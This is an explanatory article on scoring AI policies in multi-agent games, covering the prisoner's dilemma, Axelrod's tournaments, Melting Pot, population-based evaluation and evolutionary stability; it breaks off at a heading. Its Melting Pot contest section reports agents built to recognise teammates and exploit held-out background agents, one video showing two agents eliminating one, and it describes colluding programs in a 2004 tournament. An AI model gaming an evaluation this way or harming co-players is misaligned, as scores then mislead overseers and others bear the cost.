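# Evaluating AI policies against populations of other adapting agents

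## Why does a policy's score depend on which agents it meets?

Multi-agent evaluation is the study of how well an AI system performs in settings such as auctions, negotiations, road traffic or a shared computing service, where the result of its actions depends partly on what people, companies or other AI systems do. The field takes most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions. It also borrows from evolutionary game theory, which grew out of biologists' work on animal conflict and which economists and computer scientists now use to study how behaviour spreads through a population.

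Unlike a score on a set of mathematics problems, a policy's score in a game depends on the other players. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods for studying games by simulation, argue that one generally cannot judge a player's strategy without considering what the others have chosen. Their running example is a series of auctions with three bidders, each of whom offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to them. A bidder who offered 30 percent earned 51.5 on average when both rivals did the same, but 28.0 when both offered 70 percent. The rivals' bids also changed which strategy was better, since offering 50 percent earned less than offering 30 percent against the low bidders (44.2 versus 51.5) but more against the high bidders (29.9 versus 28.0).

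### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. Game theorists call this a strategy. A policy can be one line of code or a large language model with a prompt. An agent's *payoff* is a number that measures how well it did in an interaction, by its own objective. The other agents in the interaction are its *co-players*, whether rivals or partners. The *population mix* is the share of each policy among the agents it may meet.

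The evaluator usually defines the payoff, but an agent may be pursuing something else. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial language models in a game where six players, each with 40 units, pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target, a catastrophe may destroy what the players have kept. When the researchers set the risk of catastrophe to zero, players could only lose money by paying in, yet four of the five models still paid. Most of the models paid less once the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered. A low cash score in such a game may therefore reflect a different goal as much as poor play.

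*Self-play* is a test in which copies of the same policy fill every seat. It is easy to run and works well for some purposes, such as testing whether copies of one language model can coordinate without communicating when each is told that its counterpart is a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), they could do so in most types of two-player game, though results were much less reliable in team games. But self-play doesn't show how a policy behaves with different partners. Huynh and colleagues point out that a model that bases its choices on the stakes and one that follows a fixed habit can produce identical records in self-play. The difference appears when they play with others. When the researchers placed each model with five scripted players whose behaviour made every contribution a loss, none of the models settled on contributing nothing.

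Contributing nothing was the *best response* there, meaning the policy that earns the most against a given set of co-players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies in which every player's policy is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by changing only their own. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and some may be much worse for everybody than others.

### A worked example

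In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his work on cooperation, and later studies such as *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) also use them. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

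Suppose now that the same two players meet for ten rounds, and consider just two policies. A constant defector defects every time. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies its co-player's previous move.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 10 × 3 = 30 each. Two constant defectors earn 10 × 1 = 10 each. When the two policies meet, the defector earns 5 in the first round and tit-for-tat earns 0. Both then defect for nine rounds, earning 1 each per round, so the defector finishes with 14 and tit-for-tat with 9.

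| Policy | Payoff against tit-for-tat | Payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so the table alone cannot settle which policy is superior. The population mix can. Let x be the share of tit-for-tat among the agents that one might meet, and let everybody else be a constant defector. The average payoffs are then:

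Tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

Constant defector: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

The two average scores are equal when 17x = 1, so x = 1/17, or about 6 percent. Below that share the constant defector earns more, and above it tit-for-tat does. When tit-for-tat makes up 2 percent of the population, it averages 9.42 and the constant defector averages 10.08. At 50 percent, the averages are 19.5 and 12. Two evaluators who drew test partners from these two populations would therefore rank the policies in opposite orders, even though both had measured correctly.

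The share of the population that must play tit-for-tat before it earns more than defection depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give a general formula for this threshold in games between two policies. With Axelrod's payoffs and n rounds, it comes to 1/(2n − 3), provided that n is greater than 2. Tit-for-tat therefore needs more than a third of the population in a three-round game, but only about half a percent in a hundred-round game. Tit-for-tat also won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, but Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed data from the first one and found that its success depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion of success and the payoffs.

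Ranking by average score matters because tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent. It ties with a copy of itself and loses 9 to 14 against a defector. Its high average comes entirely from matches in which both sides do well, so ranking by matches won would place it below constant defection.

If these are the only two policies, each is the best response to itself, since 30 is more than 14 and 10 is more than 9. Universal tit-for-tat and universal defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, although players earn three times as much in the first. But whether a policy is a best response depends on which other policies are considered. A late defector, which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat, so once it is included, tit-for-tat is no longer the best response to itself. Against the late defector, a policy that defects from the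 ninth round earns 30, while a second late defector would earn 28, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) discusses the hundred-round version, where defecting in the last round also raises a player's score, and notes that people in experiments also cooperate less as the end approaches. An evaluator who leaves out the late defector will wrongly report that tit-for-tat is safe from exploitation.

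### How the mix itself changes

So far x has been a given. If agents tend to take up policies that earn more, x will move, and the usual way to describe the movement is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. A policy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average:

dx/dt = x(f − F)

Here x is the policy's share, f is its payoff against the current mix and F is the average payoff of the whole population. The factor x is there because a policy with more users has more users to copy. For tit-for-tat in the ten-round game, the equation becomes:

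dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1)

The sign of the last bracket determines whether tit-for-tat's share of the population grows or shrinks. A share below 1/17 shrinks towards zero, and a share above 1/17 grows until everyone uses tit-for-tat. At exactly 1/17 the share stays constant, but the smallest change in it starts it growing or shrinking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the equation from a rule for successive generations. A policy's next share is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If tit-for-tat starts at 50 percent, the average payoff is 15.75, and one step raises tit-for-tat's share to 50 × 19.5/15.75, or about 62 percent. If it starts at 2 percent, one step lowers its share to about 1.9 percent. The derivation assumes a very large population in which agents meet at random. The rule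 also cannot introduce new policies, since a policy with a share of zero stays at zero.

The equation also applies outside biology, since the shares can change because animals reproduce or because people copy their neighbours. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses it to examine whether populations of language-model agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can withstand groups of hostile agents.

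### Reaction, learning and replacement

People say that agents "adapt" when they mean quite different processes, which usually run at different speeds.

The fastest form of adaptation is reaction within a single interaction. Tit-for-tat answers a defection in the next round, though its rule never changes. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked language models to write strategies for group games and then turn them into code. The code then stayed fixed, but it took the whole history of play as input, so it still responded to what others did. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks that reacted far more flexibly. After training against a wide variety of opponents in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma, the networks could work out what sort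 of opponent they faced and switch to a best response before the game ended.

Learning across interactions changes the policy itself. In the same experiments, training adjusted the networks' parameters after batches of games, so an agent would enter its next game with a different rule from the one it had used before. A network that identifies its opponent mid-game is also learning in the everyday sense, but its policy stays fixed during the game. The distinction matters for evaluation because an evaluator can observe this kind of reaction by running one game to its end, but needs a series of games to observe learning that changes the policy.

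Replacement can change the population mix without any agent learning. Users may imitate a neighbour whose assistant does better, companies may buy a rival product, and unprofitable agents may go out of business. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a market of twenty agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their prompts. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic problems. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for the length of the output, it fell from 37 to 10 percent. Rewriting the prompts might have shifted accuracy by itself, so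 the researchers also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose to 67 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the rewriting is unlikely to explain the fall in the second market.

The usual order of speeds does not always hold. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) observe in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an AI developer can change a policy in days when the same change might take an organisation months, while new skills, laws and social norms take weeks to years. A user can replace one software agent with another in minutes, long before employees at any organisation have learned to deal with the old one.

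Nearly every measurement in this field lets agents react to each other, because a policy includes how an agent reacts. The measurements differ in whether the policies themselves, and the share of agents using each one, can also change. An average payoff against a chosen set of test partners holds both fixed. So does an invasion test, which compares a rare newcomer's payoff with that of the established agents and uses the difference as a sign of whether the newcomer would become more common. The replicator equation and the fixation probability (the chance that one newcomer's policy ends up used by a whole finite population) let the shares change but keep the list of policies and the payoff table fixed. An empirical game, a payoff table that researchers estimate by running policies against each other, also keeps the policies fixed, though some methods of ranking them let the shares change.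 In a dynamic evaluation, the co-players change their policies in response to the one under test. Policy regret also allows for such responses, because it compares what a policy earned with what the best alternative would have earned once the others had reacted to that alternative.

### Earning, spreading and benefiting the group

A single score tends to blur three questions: whether the policy scores well, whether it would spread, and whether it leaves the group better off. The answers can differ, as they do for the late defector. In a population of tit-for-tat players, it scores 32 per match while the residents score 30 against each other, so it would spread. It would continue to spread as late defectors became common, because against them it scores 28 and tit-for-tat scores only 27. Although it outperforms tit-for-tat at every stage, once everyone has adopted it, everyone scores 28 instead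 of the original 30.

A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors is the opposite case. It earns 9 against a defector, while defectors earn 10 against each other, so it would die out under the replicator equation. But it and its co-player earn 23 in total, compared with 20 for two defectors. Its presence benefits the group, though the gain goes to its co-player.

The gap also appears in games with more than two players. Huynh and colleagues prove that in the shared-pool game, whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff within a group, whether or not the group reaches its target. The only exception is when missing the target makes the catastrophe certain. They also simulated a population of a single group, in which agents tended to copy higher earners. This copying favoured the model that contributed least, and the group reached its target less often.

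## Which agents should a policy be tested with?

An evaluator testing a policy in a game must choose the other players. One way is to invite people to submit policies and have the entries play each other. Robert Axelrod did this in two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he reported in 1980. Tit-for-tat won both, and many readers took the result as general advice on how to behave. Researchers have since rerun and re-analysed the tournaments and found that the result depended heavily on which programs happened to enter.

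### Axelrod's tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma. He received 14 programs and added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, and the one with the most total points won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match, and the runner-up averaged 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect.

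Axelrod then published his analysis and called for new entries. Tit-for-tat won again, this time in a field of 63 programs. Entrants did not know how long the matches would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round.

A program can do well in such a tournament by exploiting weak entries that nobody would keep using for long. Axelrod therefore also ran an "ecological" version, in which successful programs became more common each generation. The scores from the first tournament, where the 15 programs averaged about 411 points per match, can illustrate this. If each program's share grows in proportion to its score, tit-for-tat's share rises from 6.7 to 8.2 percent in one generation, while the random program's share falls from 6.7 to 4.5 percent. The combined share of the eight nice programs rises from 53 to 63 percent, so every program's score afterward depends more on how it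 does against nice programs.

*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that tit-for-tat's two wins and its strong results in these evolutionary experiments led people to regard it as the most robust basic strategy. But the ecological version only changes the shares of submitted programs, so it can't show how tit-for-tat would do against any others.

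### How the winner depends on the field and the rules

The table of scores that Rapoport and colleagues reproduce shows that tit-for-tat's lead in the first tournament depended on which other programs were entered. The nice programs earned almost the same against each other, so their ranking depended largely on two programs that were not nice, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Against one of these, Downing, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and the runner-up 601, but the other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309. Without Downing, the program that came third would have won with an average of 509 points per match, compared with 498 for tit-for-tat.

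Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final round. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 percent of the 756,756 tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 percent. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent of the two-stage tournaments, which supports Axelrod's view that it paid to be nice among these programs. The results do not prove that some other program was the best, because the two-stage format is no more natural than Axelrod's.

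Tit-for-tat's win in the second tournament was more secure. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code for all 63 programs. They ran the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen that originally came third won 31 percent. When they added newer strategies one at a time from a library of 209, tit-for-tat still won in 85 percent of cases.

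However, this field suited tit-for-tat. The programs in it cooperated 75 percent of the time on average. Entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first win, and many had designed their programs to resemble it or to get along with it. When Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament, tit-for-tat finished outside the top 16, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th.

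Borufsen's program also overtook tit-for-tat when the researchers added a 1 percent chance of error to every move in the original tournament. Errors hurt tit-for-tat because one accidental defection can start a long cycle of retaliation. The comparison is a little unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, since entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known to expect errors.

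Glynatsi and Knight drew random sets of between 3 and 195 strategies from a library, rather than choosing them by hand, and ran 45,686 tournaments of four types: standard, with random errors, with a chance that any round might be the last, and with both complications. None of the fifteen best strategies in standard tournaments made the top fifteen in any other type. Tit-for-tat ranked higher in standard tournaments than in the other types, but even there it typically finished about a third of the way down the table.

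Even with random sampling, the choice of range to sample from affected the result. In the tournaments with an uncertain ending, the chance that a match would stop after each round could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Many matches therefore ended almost at once, and most of the top strategies were defectors. When Glynatsi and Knight looked only at tournaments where that chance was below 10 percent, defectors no longer dominated.

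Most of the top strategies in the standard tournaments had a different advantage, because researchers had trained them to do well against the same library. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports another large tournament, with 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat never came first in 50,000 repetitions.

### Melting Pot: testing agents with strangers

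In a tournament, the test partners are whatever other people have submitted. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind for agents that learn by trial and error, instead uses partners that its designers build and keep out of training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic, so the cars need to drive well in both cases, and among drivers they have never encountered.

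Each test *scenario* combines a physical setting with a set of co-players. The setting, or *substrate*, consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The co-players come from a *background population* that the designers made. In a substrate called Clean Up, for example, players must divide their time between cleaning, which helps everybody, and collecting rewards for themselves. One of the background agents for Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

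An evaluation then has three steps:

1. Researchers train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but without the background population.
2. The evaluator fills some of the seats with the trained agents and the rest with background agents, and runs the game many times.
3. The evaluator averages the payoffs of the m trained agents, ignoring those of the background agents: score = (sum of the trained agents' expected payoffs) / m.

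The trained agents cannot update their policies during the test, so the score measures how well their existing policies work with strangers.

Melting Pot calls a scenario *resident mode* when the agents under test fill most of the seats and *visitor mode* when they fill only a few. In evolutionary game theory, "residents" are instead the agents already established when a newcomer arrives. A newcomer that joins an established population is therefore in Melting Pot's visitor mode.

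A policy needs to do well in both modes, when few agents use it and when many do, because it can work for one agent and fail for a group. For example, one agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm, while a group of such agents can destroy the resource. Melting Pot also includes self-play scenarios, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a way of asking what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

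The first version had more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 250 scenarios in more than 50 substrates. In an unexpected early result, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

### The contests of 2023 and 2024

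A public contest in 2023 used this method (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Teams prepared agents for four substrates using 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on 51 held-out scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final phase, eight beat the best existing baseline.

The winning team wrote rules by hand for each substrate instead of training its agents, including rules for telling its own agents apart from background agents. The organisers had assumed that entries would rely on learning and would not exploit this difference. Many of the high-scoring teams left the background agents with low payoffs. In one video, two agents from the same team eliminate the only background agent and then share its territory. The contest ranked teams only by their own agents' payoffs, so such behaviour did not lower their ranking.

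The top two teams also owed their positions to strong results in a few substrates and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. Teams also received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response.

The next contest, in 2024, used language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on 25 teams in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The teams' agents had to haggle over prices, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages and handle other social situations in text. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as its memory and the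 steps it followed before acting.

The organisers again used visitor and resident scenarios and hid the final ones. They also included some uncooperative background agents, to check whether entrants would notice that there was nothing to gain from cooperating. The leading entries then played each other. The average agent scored 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline the organisers called the rational agent.

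Several participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had done much better in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones. The low scores may therefore reflect teams tuning their agents too closely to the public scenarios, as well as the model's limits. Whatever the cause, the scores are a poor guide to how the far stronger models of 2026 would perform.

### Average return and worst-case loss

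An evaluator must also decide how to combine the results from different test partners. An average can hide a disastrous result against one opponent. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) therefore use two scores in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. Their test population is 43 programs, or bots, from competitions in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a player gains a point for each round won and loses one for each round lost.

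The first score, *population return*, is a policy's average result against a bot drawn at random from the 43. The second, *within-population exploitability*, is the largest amount by which any of the 43 bots beats the policy. Subtracting the second from the first gives a combined score:

| Policy | Average return | Worst-case loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
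| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random choice | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

The average return is misleading by itself because it depends on how many weak bots are in the set. The competition organiser deliberately included some, such as one that always plays rock. Beating this bot in every round adds 1,000/43, or about 23 points, to a policy's average. But a policy has to depart from random play to exploit weak bots, and a stronger opponent may then be able to predict it. Phasenbott has a higher average return than Biopic, but Phasenbott loses to one of the bots by 112 points.

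The worst-case loss is misleading for the opposite reason. Choosing at random is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so no opponent can expect to beat it. (The 9.3 in the table is due to chance.) But a random player can't expect to beat anyone either, even the bot that always plays rock. The same problem arises in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. The lowest payoff was 9 for tit-for-tat and 10 for a constant defector, so an evaluator who looked only at the worst case would prefer the defector and miss the 30 points that two tit-for-tat players each earn.

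The worst-case loss also covers only the opponents in the set. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents to beat each bot, the bots' average worst-case loss rose from 316 to 420. The combined score gives the two parts equal weight, but another evaluator might weight them differently. For example, a company that will face determined adversaries has reason to give more weight to the worst case.

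The best agent that the researchers trained for this benchmark had practised against both the 43 bots and another learning agent of the same kind, which could look for its weaknesses. Its average return was 258 and its worst-case loss was 11. However, it was tested with the same bots it had trained with.

### Known and unknown opponents

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much such familiarity matters. An agent trained against all 43 bots reached an average return of about 220. The researchers then trained agents against 33 of the bots and tested them on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different sets of ten. The average return fell to between 120 and 130. A random player would have scored about zero, so some of what the agents learned carried over to unfamiliar bots, but close to half of the original score had come from training against the same bots used in the test.

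*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop and a change in the ranking. It compared three systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that plays capture-the-flag with teams of three simulated boats. Each system keeps the versions that score best against a set of opponents. The researchers tested the final programs against five opponents from this process and five new ones.

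With the same underlying language model, a system called ShinkaEvolve won 78 percent of games against the familiar opponents but only 34 percent against the new ones. The researchers' own system, FAMOU, went from 74 to 62 percent. An evaluator who used only the familiar opponents would have preferred ShinkaEvolve, even though it did much worse than FAMOU against the new ones. The new opponents may have been harder to beat, but that alone doesn't explain why ShinkaEvolve's win rate fell so much further, since both systems faced the same ten.

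Unlike ShinkaEvolve, FAMOU adds its own best programs to the set of opponents as it runs, so later versions have to beat earlier ones. It also gives more weight to the hardest opponent and tests promising programs over more games. Li and colleagues removed these features one at a time, but they ran each variant only once, and FAMOU used more computing than its rivals, so it is unclear which features helped. In a 2026 competition against other teams' entries, a FAMOU program came first in the round-robin with physical boats and third in simulation.

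Testing with too few games can be as misleading as testing with familiar opponents. In early trials, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between a program's score over three games per opponent and its score over 20 to 40. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) paired ten language models with each other in five simple games and estimated that a stable comparison required about 150 repetitions of each pairing. They note that about five repetitions are often enough for ordinary question-and-answer tests.

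### Who chooses the population?

The main objection to all these methods is that the choice of test population can decide the result. One program's presence was enough to give tit-for-tat its first win. Entrants can also influence the population. Glynatsi and Knight describe a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, in which a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise and help each other. Three of them took the top places.

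Hiding the test partners stops developers from tuning a policy to them, which matters because policies have scored lower against unfamiliar opponents. But hiding the partners does not make them a good sample of the agents that the policy will meet in use. The same people usually design both the public and the hidden partners, so both sets may have the same gaps.

Another option is to make the population diverse. Melting Pot, for example, trains its background agents with different rewards, so that some specialise and others pursue the ordinary goal of the game. A large population is not necessarily diverse, however. Axelrod found that programs' results against just five of the 63 entries in his second tournament accounted for 98 percent of the variation in their average scores, so most of the other opponents added little information. Knight and colleagues repeated the analysis and got 96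 percent.

The evaluator can also report results separately for each opponent or mix. A single average would conceal differences like those in the study by Mammadli and colleagues. Llama 3.3, the largest of the ten models, scored highest in a game where two firms decide how much to produce. It came second to last in Chicken, where each player gains by standing firm if the other yields, but both do badly if neither yields. The smallest Granite model scored highest in Chicken without ever standing firm. A middle-sized Granite model stood firm in 96 percent of rounds and came last, but it would have done better against opponents that mostly yielded.

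In a two-player game, readers can use a table of results against each opponent to calculate the average score for any mix of opponents they expect, as in the earlier example of tit-for-tat and the constant defector. In larger groups, the co-players also affect each other, so the evaluator has to run each mix separately. Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes are two such mixes. Some ranking methods calculate each policy's share of the mix from the match results, by finding an equilibrium of the game between policies, instead of having the evaluator set it by hand.

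Separate results for each opponent let readers choose the shares themselves, but evaluators still have to choose which opponents to include. They tend to pick opponents that react without learning, such as tit-for-tat or the Clean Up agent that cleans only while others do. A policy that finds a way to exploit such opponents can keep doing so for the whole evaluation, whereas a competing company losing money to that policy would probably change its own policy.

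## Can a new policy spread when it is rare?

When a new policy arrives, almost every agent it meets uses the established policy, so its early payoff depends almost entirely on how it does against that policy rather than against copies of itself. The invasion test relies on this and needs only two numbers, but it can mislead when newcomers arrive in groups, when several kinds arrive together or when the residents change their behaviour.

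### Invasion fitness

Write u(A, B) for the payoff to an agent that uses policy A when its co-player uses policy B. If the residents use R and a rare newcomer uses N, then:

invasion fitness of N = u(N, R) − u(R, R)

Invasion fitness is the newcomer's payoff among the residents minus the residents' payoff among themselves. It leaves out payoffs from meeting a newcomer because such meetings are rare at this stage. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, note that fitness in population dynamics means the rate at which a population initially grows. The replicator equation gives the same quantity, because while the newcomer is rare, the population's average payoff is practically u(R, R), and the newcomer's share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its invasion fitness.

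The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. The table adds a constant cooperator, which cooperates in every round whatever its co-player does.

| Payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Constant cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors has an invasion fitness of 9 − 10 = −1, so it fails to spread. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players also fails, with an invasion fitness of 14 − 30 = −16. Among constant cooperators, the same defector has an invasion fitness of 50 − 30 = +20, so it spreads. A lone constant cooperator among tit-for-tat players has an invasion fitness of zero, so the test is inconclusive.

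### Evolutionary stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price dealt with such ties in 1973, when they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in a paper on animal conflict. A resident policy R is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative N, one of these conditions holds:

- u(R, R) > u(N, R), so the newcomer earns less among the residents than they do.
- u(R, R) = u(N, R) and u(R, N) > u(N, N), so the newcomer ties with the residents, but the residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

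A Nash equilibrium requires only that u(R, R) is at least as large as u(N, R). Evolutionary stability also requires the residents to win the tie-break if the two are equal. Tit-for-tat doesn't win it against the constant cooperator, since every payoff between the two is 30. Among the three policies in the table, universal tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable. Constant defection is evolutionarily stable because both alternatives earn less than 10 against it. It is the only stable policy of the three, and a population that uses it earns the least.

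*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) defines stability in terms of an *invasion barrier*, a share of the population below which newcomers earn less than residents. Two stable policies can have barriers of very different sizes. If tit-for-tat and constant defection are the only policies, both are stable, but the barrier is 1/17 for a population of defectors and 16/17 for a population of tit-for-tat players.

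### Neutral drift

Constant cooperators can spread by chance in a population of tit-for-tat players, because everyone cooperates and both policies earn the same payoff. Bovier and Kraut describe a standard model of this *neutral drift*, in which each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the old one. If a policy has share p in a population of N agents, its share in the next generation has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. A policy with a 10 percent share typically moves by about 3 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, and by about 0.3 points in a population of 10,000.

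The drift matters because constant cooperators never retaliate. Let c be their share, and let everyone else play tit-for-tat. A rare defector then earns:

50c + 14(1 − c) = 14 + 36c

The residents all earn 30, so the defector does better once c exceeds 16/36, or about 44 percent.

Even then, the defectors may not take over. Suppose a few of them arrive when constant cooperators make up 60 percent of the population. Under the replicator equation, the defectors rise to about 21 percent, but cooperators lose more to them than tit-for-tat players do. As cooperators become rarer, the defectors have fewer players to exploit and die out, leaving cooperators at about a quarter of the population. The defectors take over permanently only if they arrive when cooperators make up more than 8/9 of the population.

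A small, constant share of defectors can stop the drift toward constant cooperation before it becomes dangerous. If 1 percent of the population always defects and nearly all the rest play tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat scores 29.79 and a constant cooperator 29.70, so the two no longer tie. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that new variants made cooperation more robust against neutral invasion in its model. However, *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that tit-for-tat may also have a disadvantage, because its user has to interpret the co-player's last move. If this lowers its score by even 0.1 points per match and there are no defectors, constant cooperators have positive invasion fitness and don't depend on drift to spread.

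### Why no pure strategy is stable in the repeated game

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no policy without random choices is evolutionarily stable, although Axelrod's work had suggested that policies such as tit-for-tat were. When a whole population uses such a policy, a newcomer can behave exactly as the residents do and differ only in situations they never create, so it scores the same as they do. A third policy can create those situations and let the newcomer score higher than the residents.

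*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) illustrates the argument with two newcomers. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its co-player. In the ten-round game, tit-for-two-tats earns 30 points among tit-for-tat players, the same as they do. When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, the two take turns exploiting each other and earn 25 each. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats earns 27 because it ignores the opening defection and both players cooperate for the remaining nine rounds.

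Tit-for-two-tats therefore earns more than tit-for-tat and spreads, as long as a few suspicious players keep appearing. Its success also helps the suspicious players, who earn 32 points among players of tit-for-two-tats. Among tit-for-tat players they would fail, because they would earn 25 points while the residents earn 30.

The theorem applies to games in which players do not know which round will be the last. After each round, the chance of another must exceed the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. With Axelrod's payoffs the two fractions are 1/2 and 1/3, so the result holds whenever the chance of another round is above one third, which means games that last more than one and a half rounds on average.

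The result also requires that several kinds of newcomer can be present at once and that nobody makes mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be stable if players sometimes err, provided that the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors create the situations in which two policies act differently, so the difference affects their payoffs. Constant defection meets the best-response requirement, since nobody gains by cooperating with an agent that will defect regardless. Without errors, even policies that choose randomly are not stable. Brembs notes that Lorberbaum extended the instability proof to them in 1994.

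In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) use the term *indirect invasion* for one in which a neutral policy must spread before another policy can invade. They report that a population can leave any Nash equilibrium this way, including uncooperative ones, if the game is long enough. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat always defects in a population of defectors, so it does as well as they do and can spread by drift. A policy that cooperates twice before it starts copying earns 27 points against the suspicious players and 8 against the defectors in the ten-round game. It therefore beats the residents' 10 points once suspicious players exceed 2/19 of the population, or about 11 percent.

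García and van Veelen also simulated populations in which small programs could mutate into programs of any size. These populations cycled between cooperation and defection. The researchers conclude that more sophisticated agents would not end the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which kinds of new policies appear. So even if an evaluator finds that no single challenger can invade a policy, a pair of challengers might still be able to.

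### Newcomers that arrive together

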